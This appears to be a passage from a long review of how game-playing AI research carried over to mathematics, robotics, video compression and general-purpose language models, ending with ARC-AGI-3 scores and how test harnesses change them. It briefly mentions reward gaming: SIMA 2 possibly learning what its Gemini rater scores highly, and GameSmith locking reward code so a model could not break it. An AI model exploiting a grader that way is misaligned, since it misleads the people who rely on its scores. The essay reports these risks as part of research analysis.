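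Suppose the target is 500 kilobits per second and past attempts averaged 490, with a quality of 38. A new attempt at 498 with a quality of 38.4 earns a reward of 1. An attempt at 510 earns −1, even if its quality is 40, because it exceeded the target. The agent learns to prioritize staying within the target over improving picture quality.

On 3,062 five-second clips, the new agent produced files that were on average 6.28% smaller than the existing encoder's at the same quality. The gain is modest but practical, and the paper records which parts of the method came from game research. DeepMind trained a new network for the task, so no skill at Go or Atari was transferred.

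Hubert and colleagues list other results from what they call the AlphaZero family, including more efficient algorithms for sorting and for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). AlphaTensor, the matrix program, treated the search for an algorithm as a single-player game, so it is also technically linked to AlphaZero.

The link is weaker for AlphaEvolve, a later coding agent that also found a new way to multiply matrices. Hassabis writes that it explores possible programs just as AlphaGo searched for the best move. But many programs, including ones written long before AlphaGo, explore possibilities, so the comparison shows at most a resemblance.

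### AlphaFold's debt to AlphaGo

Hassabis presents AlphaFold, DeepMind's most celebrated scientific result, as following from AlphaGo. He says that AlphaGo showed a program could search a huge number of possibilities, and that DeepMind then turned to the hard problem of predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

The methods were very different, though. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version that made the breakthrough, used supervised learning, or training on examples with known answers. These were mainly protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. The program had no opponent, chose no moves and didn't learn from wins and losses. AlphaGo had also started with supervised learning, on human games, but that technique is much older and was available to every laboratory.

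Game research seems to have helped AlphaFold mostly by providing confidence, staff and money. Hassabis says he knew the moment AlphaGo won in Seoul that the technology was ready for science. He led the company through both projects, so the win may well have influenced what he chose to attempt next.

The financial contribution of games is harder to trace. Gary Marcus said in 2019 that DeepMind had spent $530 million more than it earned in the previous year. A company with such losses needs an owner willing to keep funding it, and AlphaGo's famous win probably helped persuade Google to do so. If so, games contributed to AlphaFold by helping to secure funding for research that used other methods.

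### What became of AlphaStar's techniques

Kahn (2019) suggested in *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2* that AlphaStar's techniques could be useful in drug research, weather forecasting and factory management. The same year, Kai Arulkumaran, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, told Scientific American that AlphaStar's training league made sense for many real-life applications. Vinyals told Smithsonian magazine that the project's two main lessons were that training in a competitive league could work very well in complex environments and that imitation alone achieved more than researchers had supposed.

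DeepMind followed up the second lesson in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which uses StarCraft II to study offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings and never plays during training. Many practical problems call for a similar approach. A hospital, for example, can't let a program try treatments at random to see which work. The paper's best agents won 90% of their games against the original AlphaStar's imitation agent, although both had learned only from recorded games.

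This removes one obstacle to using such methods elsewhere, AlphaStar's need for a simulator that could run thousands of games at once. But the researchers still tested the agents in StarCraft II, so the result shows that the game was useful for developing a method, but not yet that the method works on patients or in factories.

Much of the other follow-up work also stayed close to games. The *'AlphaStar' directory*, a reading list on writer Gwern Branwen's website, includes two further attempts to build strong StarCraft II agents, software for training leagues, and tools for studying several agents at once. It is one person's selection and may omit other uses.

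There is little evidence of the league being used outside games. Kahn reported that Waymo, the self-driving car company, had used self-play to improve its driving software, but he compared this with DeepMind's work on Go and didn't mention a league. DeepMind has since worked on weather prediction, one of the uses it had suggested for AlphaStar's techniques. Hassabis mentions that work in his retrospective without connecting it to StarCraft.

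The league has not spread further, plausibly because it solved a problem that arises when opponents keep changing how they play, which can make an agent keep returning to earlier strategies. AlphaProof and the compression agent did not need a league because a proof checker and a video encoder don't change their behaviour to beat the agent.

### Vinyals and language models

Vinyals is the clearest connection between AlphaStar and general-purpose models. He led the AlphaStar team and later became technical co-lead of Gemini, according to the podcast No Priors. He still held that role in May 2026, when he appeared on another podcast in *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning* (2026).

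Oriol Vinyals's career also shows ideas moving into game research from outside it. Before AlphaStar, he had worked on machine translation and on sequence-to-sequence learning, in which a network turns one series of items into another. The Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Oriol Vinyals*, from April 2019, covers this background and an earlier StarCraft program he had helped write at Berkeley, which followed hand-written rules, such as attacking once it had more than three units. In 2014, Hassabis suggested that he come to DeepMind and try again with a program that learned.

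AlphaStar shares some methods with language models because its designers took them from earlier research outside games. It chooses units with a pointer network, which Vinyals had published in 2015, before he joined DeepMind. It also uses the transformer, which came from research on translation.

AlphaStar and Gemini shared a leader, so some experience probably carried over, such as knowing how to run very large training projects, but this doesn't show which techniques, if any, came from the StarCraft work. The closest candidate in Vinyals's 2019 remarks is his lesson about imitation, because language models also begin by predicting what people did next. Kahn had already compared AlphaStar's first stage to software that completes sentences in 2019.

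### Imitation followed by reward

The similarity goes beyond the first stage. AlphaStar, AlphaProof and many present general-purpose models all learn by imitation first and from reward later.

| Stage | AlphaStar | AlphaProof | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad imitation | 971,000 recorded games | Code and mathematical text | Text and other data of many kinds |
| Narrower imitation | 16,000 games won by strong players | Steps from human-written proofs | Examples of good answers |
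| Reward | Winning against the league | Short proofs that Lean accepts | People's ratings or automatic checks |

Developers of language models also often penalise a model for moving too far from the version that learned by imitation, much as DeepMind did with AlphaStar.

None of this shows that today's models descend from AlphaStar. AlphaGo followed the same sequence earlier, so it is the more likely source if the idea came from game research at all. The penalty uses a standard measure from statistics, so different teams could easily have come up with it independently.

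Hassabis writes that the latest Gemini models think and reason using some of the techniques DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero. This is weaker evidence than the detailed account of AlphaProof, because he runs DeepMind and names no particular technique. But his claim is plausible, because reinforcement learning has become important for models that reason. Hubert and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as evidence that it works well at large scale, though neither example shows that the developers took the idea from games.

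### OpenAI Five and the robot hand

In 2018, OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2 and trained a robot hand to turn a block to a chosen position. According to OpenAI, both projects used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same system for running it on many computers.

The robot hand needed a new network and its own simulator. OpenAI trained the network entirely in simulation, varying details such as friction and the size of the block. A real hand always differs a little from a simulated one, but the network had trained on so much variation that it could handle this difference too. In 2019, OpenAI used the same code, with a more elaborate way of varying the simulation, to train the hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

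This is good evidence that a system built for large-scale game training can be useful in robotics, but weaker evidence that the game was necessary. OpenAI had already tested the algorithm on simulated robots and Atari games before Dota 2, so the Dota 2 work may have contributed little more than engineering to the robot hand.

### Marcus's objection

Marcus doubted in 2019 that methods like these would work well outside games. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Gary Marcus*, he said that nobody could apply the technology behind AlphaGo to reading and get anywhere, and that DeepMind had tried similar techniques on language and found them much less productive.

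He said this was because chess and Go are closed problems. Their rules never change and a Go board has only 361 points, while the next sentence in a book could be anything. He had made a related argument earlier in Edge's *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, saying that DeepMind's Atari agents relied on hidden tricks that worked better in Atari games than in the real world. Fridman replied that language seemed closer to Go than to the physical world, because possible sentences, though huge in number, are much more constrained than what can happen in a room.

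Since then, methods from games have produced results in mathematics, video compression and robotics, which counts against the broad version of Marcus's objection. The cases also suggest that he put the boundary in the wrong place. AlphaProof's moves are lines of text, and it can write a very large number of them, so a limited set of moves was not essential. In all the successful cases, a computer could easily run many attempts and score each one. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, the encoder's output has a measurable size and quality, and a simulator shows whether the block has turned.

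Some of his objection still holds. Many real problems have neither a simulator that takes little compute to run nor a reliable score, and the game methods have achieved much less on those problems.

Marcus was also right that AlphaGo's technology wouldn't be enough for reading, since the models that now answer questions about long documents learned mainly by predicting text. But his claim that reading was “completely outside the current technology” now looks wrong, because these models grew out of techniques that already existed in 2019. He might still say they don't understand what they read, but they do a great deal that he thought was out of reach. Reinforcement learning now helps to train them.

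### Whether the methods needed games

General-purpose models got most of their breadth from text prediction, which didn't depend on game research. Without AlphaGo or AlphaStar, someone would very probably still have trained large networks on large amounts of text. They might also have added reinforcement learning at about the same time, because the need for it was obvious once models could attempt problems with answers a computer could check.

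The case for games is stronger for search. The programmer Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 while working on computer Go, and AlphaGo and MuZero both build on it. Go programs needed the method because nobody could write a good formula for judging a Go position, as people had done for chess. Researchers might have invented it for some other planning problem, but in Go they needed it urgently and could quickly see whether it worked.

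Mathematics offers a rough comparison. Before AlphaProof, other teams had already combined language models with theorem provers, and some had used tree search or reinforcement learning. Hubert and colleagues report that the best systems before the 2024 Olympiad solved around 43% of a standard set of high-school competition problems, while AlphaProof solved 96% of a corrected version with two minutes of search per problem. DeepMind's approach clearly helped, but DeepMind also had far more formal problems to train on than anyone else and a great deal of computing power, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from AlphaZero. Work on automated proof was already under way, so games probably brought AlphaProof's results forward by some years at most.

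Video compression was similar. Other groups had applied reinforcement learning to the same kind of problem since 2018, before DeepMind tried MuZero on it.

Researchers also gained experience from games that they could use elsewhere. Hubert, Schrittwieser and Amol Mandhane worked on both the compression agent and AlphaProof, and Vinyals is also an author of the compression paper. They could move quickly to new problems because they had working code and years of experience with unstable training runs. They might have gained the same experience in another field, but few others offered millions of free attempts and an undisputed score.

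Later AI research could have done without AlphaStar more easily than without AlphaZero. AlphaStar's imitation stage had a precedent in AlphaGo, much of its network came from language research, and its most original part, the league, has found few uses beyond competitive games. Without the StarCraft II work, the field would lack some good research on how groups of agents learn, but AlphaProof and Gemini could probably have turned out much the same.

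## Training one agent on many games

AlphaStar trained on one game and could play no others. One response is to train a single agent on many games, so that it might learn what they have in common instead of the peculiarities of each. Researchers had argued for using many games years before AlphaStar, at first to test agents rather than train them.

### Testing agents on games they have never seen

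*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed testing agents on a random sample of games, because progress in chess had contributed so little to AI in general. The proposed test was a practical version of Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

Instead of the shortest possible description of a game, which nobody can find, Schaul and colleagues use the length of whatever description the tester has, and add a term for how long the game takes to run:

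K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

Here, l(μ) is the length in bits of the description of game μ, and τ(μ) is the computing time for one play-through. With logarithms to base 2, a game that takes 1,024 times as long to run counts as if its description were ten bits longer. The tester then draws n games at random, with probabilities proportional to 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, and averages the agent's results:

Υ̂(π) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> V(π, μ<sub>i</sub>)

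The average needs no weights because simple games already come up more often. The tester can stop at any point, and the estimate gets more accurate with every game. StarCraft II would be at most one of the n games.

The agent has a fixed amount of time for each game and decides how much of it to spend practising. Practice earns no points, and once the agent starts the scored phase, it can't return to practice. A slow learner may need nearly all its time for practice, while an agent that can reason from the rules could start the scored phase at once.

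The result still depends on the language the games are written in, much as Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the reference machine. Schaul and colleagues accept this and want a language biased toward meaningful games, so someone has to judge which games are meaningful.

Togelius later helped run a contest along these lines, the General Video Game Playing Competition. Entrants sent their programs to a server, which tested them on ten games that only the organisers had seen. Researchers therefore could not tune a system to the test games, as they can with the standard collection of more than a hundred Atari games, which Togelius otherwise thought highly of. In 2016, entrants could practise on about 60 other games. After each round, the organisers published the secret games and wrote new ones in a simple language for two-dimensional arcade games. Togelius hoped that software would eventually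 generate an endless supply of new games.

Secrecy stopped entrants from tailoring their programs to the test, but it didn't ensure that the programs learned from playing a variety of games. Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method from computer Go, did very well in the competition. It tries long sequences of random moves and keeps statistics on how they turn out. This works even in an unfamiliar game because, as Samothrakis and colleagues noted, such competitions nearly always supply a working model of the game. The method is useful and general, but its success reveals little about whether playing sixty games makes an agent better at a new one.

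### DeepMind's agents in commercial games

DeepMind trained agents on a variety of tasks. Its 2021 agents, which adapted to a new task in 30 minutes, had practised in XLand, a simulated world built for this training. Their successor, AdA (2023), adapted to new tasks within a few trials. Gato (2022) used a single network to play Atari games and perform other kinds of task.

DeepMind then moved to commercial video games. SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent, 2024) followed hundreds of short instructions, such as “Go to the campfire”, in a range of three-dimensional games. It could not write, and its vocabulary was limited to the words in its training instructions. DeepMind built the next version, described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model.

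Unlike AlphaStar, which plays to win, SIMA 2 tries to do what a user asks. It receives the screen image rather than a list of units, and it writes its actions as text, which software turns into key presses and mouse movements. DeepMind trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games licensed for the purpose, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3.

Most of the training data came from people playing these games. In one arrangement, one person watched the screen and gave instructions while another carried them out. Gemini Pro, a larger model, added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of recordings. The agent learned first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check, such as picking up a particular object.

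In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced players under the same time limits. These limits understated the players' ability, since some were as short as three seconds and players did better without them. SIMA 2 was still clearly worse than people at combat and gathering resources.

The more important test used two games that the SIMA Team had kept out of training. One was ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village. The other was Minecraft, in which players dig up materials and build with them. The Minecraft test had 50 tasks.

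| Player | ASKA | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | Mostly the simplest tasks, such as opening the map | Completed 2 of 50 kinds of task |
| SIMA 2 | Over 10% better than SIMA 1 | Completed 26 of 50 kinds of task; over 10% better than SIMA 1 |
| People on their first attempt | About 32% success on 25 tasks | About 19% success on 16 tasks |

SIMA 2 completed 26 kinds of Minecraft task, but it tried each one from 15 starting positions, so this doesn't mean that it succeeded in 52% of its attempts. The SIMA Team think the agent is approaching the level of a person playing these games for the first time, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly.

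They used people's first attempts because, after two or three tasks, the players had learned so much about the game that they no longer counted as beginners. The comparison therefore leaves out the ability to learn quickly, which the chess champion showed in her evening with a new board game and which Chollet would count as intelligence.

### What the games taught SIMA 2

SIMA 2's progress on unseen games is weak evidence that training on varied games produces broader ability, because only one of its ten training environments was new since SIMA 1. The larger changes were the Gemini model, the added reasoning and the reinforcement learning. Gemini probably made much of the difference in Minecraft, because the internet is full of text and pictures about the game. ASKA is a better test, since it only became available in June 2024 and Gemini is less likely to have learned much about it.

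Gemini also performed poorly without training on games. The SIMA Team put considerable effort into prompting untrained versions in the ten training environments, but Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and Gemini Pro at 7.0%. A model that can identify a campfire must still learn to steer a character toward one with a mouse. SIMA 2 learned that skill by training on games, and much of the knowledge that made it useful elsewhere came from Gemini. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although all its game instructions had been in English.

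To measure the effect of training on more games, researchers could train copies of the same Gemini model on one, three and ten games, with the same total amount of practice, and compare their results on ASKA. The SIMA 2 paper reports no such experiment.

Game training also made the model worse at tasks outside games. The SIMA Team compared SIMA 2 with the original model on tests unrelated to games, and the table gives the change as a percentage of the original score.

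| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Advanced science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The original model's mathematics score fell by about a quarter after the imitation stage. The SIMA Team call this "only a minor regression", which seems generous. They can fairly say that other projects did worse, since training on actions alone can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation. But SIMA 2's score fell even though the team had mixed Gemini's ordinary training data with the game recordings to prevent this.

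### Practising in generated worlds

Ten environments are a small sample of the worlds an agent might encounter. Genie 3, another DeepMind model, can generate new ones from a description or a starting image. It produces a continuous view that responds to the keyboard and mouse. An ordinary game computes each image from stored objects and rules, whereas Genie 3 predicts what the user would see after each action. If the user walks down a street, the model must generate the next building.

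A generated world has no score or list of tasks, so the SIMA Team used Gemini to supply both. One Gemini model generates a task that SIMA 2 can probably complete, and another rates the attempt from a video, on a scale of 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its rated attempts.

The team first tried this in ASKA with a fixed set of tasks. At first, SIMA 2 reached the passing mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for hours. But Gemini provided both the training reward and the final rating, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what Gemini rates highly. A separate trial is more convincing. When people gave it instructions after it had practised on tasks set by Gemini, SIMA 2 got much further through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings and built a shelter within an hour.

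SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its ratings rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, such as finding a red mushroom, even though it had not practised there. This is a modest kind of transfer between worlds, because nearly all the tasks involved finding the way to something.

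### From Snake to geometry

The agents so far were trained and tested in game-like worlds. Researchers can now test for much broader transfer, because a language model can play a game and answer a mathematics question.

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both pictures and text, on two simple games. In Snake, the model received a board with two snakes and had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it received two views of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. It trained on 36,000 examples of each game and was rewarded for correct answers. The researchers then tested it on tasks that involved no games.

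| Type of test | Before (%) | After both games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Counting and arithmetic with pictures of blocks | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| University-level questions in many subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 |

The improvement is large for blocks and geometry and small for the rest. Control experiments with Snake alone suggest that rewarding correct answers mattered. Doing so raised the average score across the first three types of test from 49.1% to 62.3%, while rewarding randomly chosen moves raised it only to 49.4%. When the model learned from the same Snake data by imitation, the average fell to 47.2%, and the mathematics score fell by almost 10 points. SIMA 2, which also learned mostly by imitation, had lost mathematical ability too.

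It's less clear that Snake itself taught the model mathematics. The prompts included hints from another language model on how to think, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple. Without these hints, the gain in mathematics shrank from 1.7 points to 0.3, and the gain in geometry from about 10 points to 5. The gain on blocks remained above 25 points.

Xie and colleagues also report that their game-trained model beat MM-Eureka, a version of the same base model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. But MM-Eureka scored only 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the base model had scored 45.6%. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have destroyed its ability to do geometry, so the low score probably has another cause, such as the way it wrote its answers. In mathematics, the game-trained model was ahead by half a point.

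### Self-play for language models

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) applied self-play, the method behind AlphaZero, to language models. The models were trained on tic-tac-toe, a trading game called Simple Negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. In each game, one model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and received a reward only at the end of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

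Kuhn poker shows why this might help with mathematics. Suppose a player holds the jack, the lowest card, and the opponent bets. The player can call, which puts two chips at stake, or fold and lose one. One of the trained models worked out the expected value (EV), the average result of each choice:

EV(call) = 0 × 2 − 1 × 2 = −2

EV(fold) = −1

Folding is better, and the same calculation solves many problems in probability.

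Many games favour one side, so Liu and colleagues adjusted the rewards in self-play by subtracting each side's average. Suppose a win at tic-tac-toe earns 1 and a loss earns −1, and the first player wins 60% of games and loses 20%. The first player's average reward is then 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4, so a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their scores on reasoning tests fell.

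The next table gives average scores on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, some models were instead trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
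| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play on three tiny games raised scores by 8 to 10.5 points in base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or answer questions. The other two models had already had such training, and they gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. This suggests that self-play mostly drew out abilities the base models already had, which ordinary training also brings out.

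The base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while random moves won 24.5%. Because the game is so simple, the model probably did worse than chance because it often failed to give a usable move. Self-play raised its average win rate over six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, but an ordinary instruction-trained model averaged 57.6% without self-play.

The benefit of practicing a game also depended on the opponent. Models that trained against random moves collapsed, and those that trained against a fixed opponent improved less because they learned to exploit its patterns of play.

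To see what carried over from games to mathematics, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1, another language model, to look for patterns in the written reasoning. It identified case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions from late in training. It identified expected-value calculations in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are consistent with transfer but don't prove it, because a model could learn to consider cases in both settings just by writing longer answers.

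*Stratagem* (2026) argues that SPIRAL's winning strategies often depend on facts specific to one game, such as a king beating a queen, and that its reward does not favour more abstract reasoning. This extends the old worry about game-specific solutions from a model's program to its reasoning.

### Stricter comparisons in 2026

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) compared training on games with training on more obvious material. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning on 100 games drawn with text symbols, and two other copies on mathematics and programming problems. All three then attempted 3,100 problems from the Reasoning Gym collection.

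| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

The model trained on games scored 1.2 points higher than the one trained on mathematics, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 2.0. The comparison may favour games, because the mathematics set contained only 100 problems while each game can produce endless new situations. Reasoning Gym also includes games among its categories, though the game-trained model did best at algebra too. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found no clear change on two tests less closely related to games, one of competition mathematics and one of software repair.

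In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent new games. They locked the parts of the code that give rewards and hide information so that the model could not break them. A second model then wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different outcomes. Including the three games from SPIRAL, this gave them 29 families of games.

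A small model first learned to imitate the play and written reasoning of a larger one, Qwen3-32B, and then improved by self-play. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Before | Imitation, SPIRAL's three games | Imitation, non-game problems | Imitation, new collection | New collection plus self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
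| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For the smallest Qwen model, imitation produced 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained. Imitating the larger model on ordinary reasoning problems, without any games, would have produced 15.3 points. When Li and colleagues kept the games but removed the written reasoning, leaving only the moves, the score fell to 28.8, far below where the model had started. So the smallest model benefited mainly from the explanations of a better reasoner.

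After the imitation stage, Li and colleagues also continued with self-play on SPIRAL's three games, which added between 0.2 and 1.9 points, compared with 10.5 in Liu and colleagues' best case. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that models which already reason well gain little. It isn't an exact replication, because they had no imitation stage before self-play and used partly different tests.

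### Whether more games help

Li and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and changed only the number of game families the small Qwen model learned from by imitation, a kind of experiment that is missing for SIMA 2. The model's average rose from 59.1 with 4 families to 63.5 with 23, and the largest gain came between 4 and 8. With all 29 families, the average rose from 57.0 to 62.3 as the number of recorded games increased to about 1,000, then hardly changed as more were added.

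This is good evidence that variety helps, and it also explains why smaller experiments barely show it. One or two extra games may be too few. In Liu and colleagues' results, training on Kuhn poker alone brought the small Qwen model's score to 43.4, and adding the other two games raised it only to 44.5. In Xie and colleagues' results, training on Snake alone brought the mathematics score to 49.4%, and adding Rotation raised it to 50.6%.

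The larger collection improved the small Qwen model most in mathematics, where it scored 6.1 points higher than with SPIRAL's three games. Li and colleagues point out that many of their new betting and trading games involve arithmetic, such as adding up cards to reach a target, which the original three don't require. The games may therefore improve mathematics partly by giving the model practice at it. That would still be useful, but it would mean that a larger collection helps because it is more likely to include the skills on the test, rather than because variety produces general ability.

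*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes an agent that trained on Minesweeper and then played FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. It got better as it played, although its underlying language model no longer changed. The same happened when the two games were swapped. This resembles the chess champion's evening much more than the Atari experiments do. But both games are well known, so some of the transfer may also come from what the model had already read about them.

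Mistral-Nemo's results are the clearest evidence that the underlying model matters. It was trained on the same three games as the Qwen models, with the same teacher, but its average fell slightly instead of rising by 15 points. Training on the larger collection raised its average by 4.8 points, but training on ordinary reasoning problems raised it more than twice as much. If the games were the main source of breadth, they should have helped all the models by more similar amounts.

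## General-purpose models tested on games

The newest game-playing agents get much of their breadth from the general-purpose models they run on. Researchers also test such models directly on games they were not built to play. A model's score on a game it has never seen, unlike AlphaStar's rank, should reveal something closer to what the chess champion showed in her evening with a new board game. How much the score reveals depends partly on the harness, the software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

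### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The main test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It follows foundation co-founder François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test's design.

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with an action.

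The designers also tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". A player needs only the Core Knowledge that infants are thought to have. To check that two games were really different, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private.

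The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Here, a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first attempt. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, because they require the player to combine what the earlier ones taught. This is how the score would work out for an invented game with five levels:

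| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |

The weighted average is 37%, although the model completed four of the five levels. A model can therefore complete most of a game and still get a middling score. A score near zero does indicate little success, because a model that completes only the first level as efficiently as people do gets about 7% for the game.

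### Learning one of the games

In a game code-named s5i5, the player operates coloured mechanisms that can lengthen, shorten and rotate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes some of the notes that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, wrote while playing it.

A model starts with a grid of 4,096 cells and no information about which ones matter. It can click on a cell and compare the grid before and after. Astra's notes list what it found this way. Their shorthand appears to mean that a click at (39, 4) shortens the mechanism of colour 9, one at (59, 11) lengthens that of colour 14, and one at (49, 18) rotates something.

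The model must also work out the goal, which no message explains. The game moves on when the player completes a level, so the model can look at what the winning positions had in common. By level 8, Astra was writing plans several steps long, such as extending mechanism 8 to length 3, retracting 10 to length 2, then shortening 8 to length 1. It had a compact description of the rules, as a person might after a few levels.

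A model's score is reduced for clicking but not for thinking. A model that clicks on everything may eventually win but get little credit, while one that guesses the rules after a few well-chosen clicks can do as well as a person. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the typical person on a level.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

When the test came out, ARC Prize (2026) contrasted a human score of 100% with 0.26% for frontier AI. The April revision of its paper puts the best model at 0.50%. These are results on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models:

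| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September | 99.9% |

Later models have scored close to the result in the last row. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026, lists scores of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It doesn't list the harness used for each score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses results from either harness, and the *Results* table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to Astra's score with the Provider Adapter. The November scores are therefore not evidence that any model has reached 100% with the Standard harness.

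Progress has also been uneven. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the original ARC puzzles but only 2.55% on the games.

### What the harness changes

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists several things a harness can decide that the games leave open: what the model remembers, which tools it has, how it organises its planning and whether it can use code to carry out a strategy. In March, ARC Prize had said its official scores would use no harness, only a short, identical prompt for every model. It didn't want to measure the human intelligence that goes into a system designed for these particular games.

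Its own experiments supported this. A team at Duke University had built a harness while working with three of the public games. On a variant of another game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The harness contained strategies that suited some games and not others.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes, and once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, it lost the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning from turn to turn and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output.

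ARC Prize replied that it used a standard approach to make comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, it had decided to report two results, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features the developer designed. Astra's two results differed greatly at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

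| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

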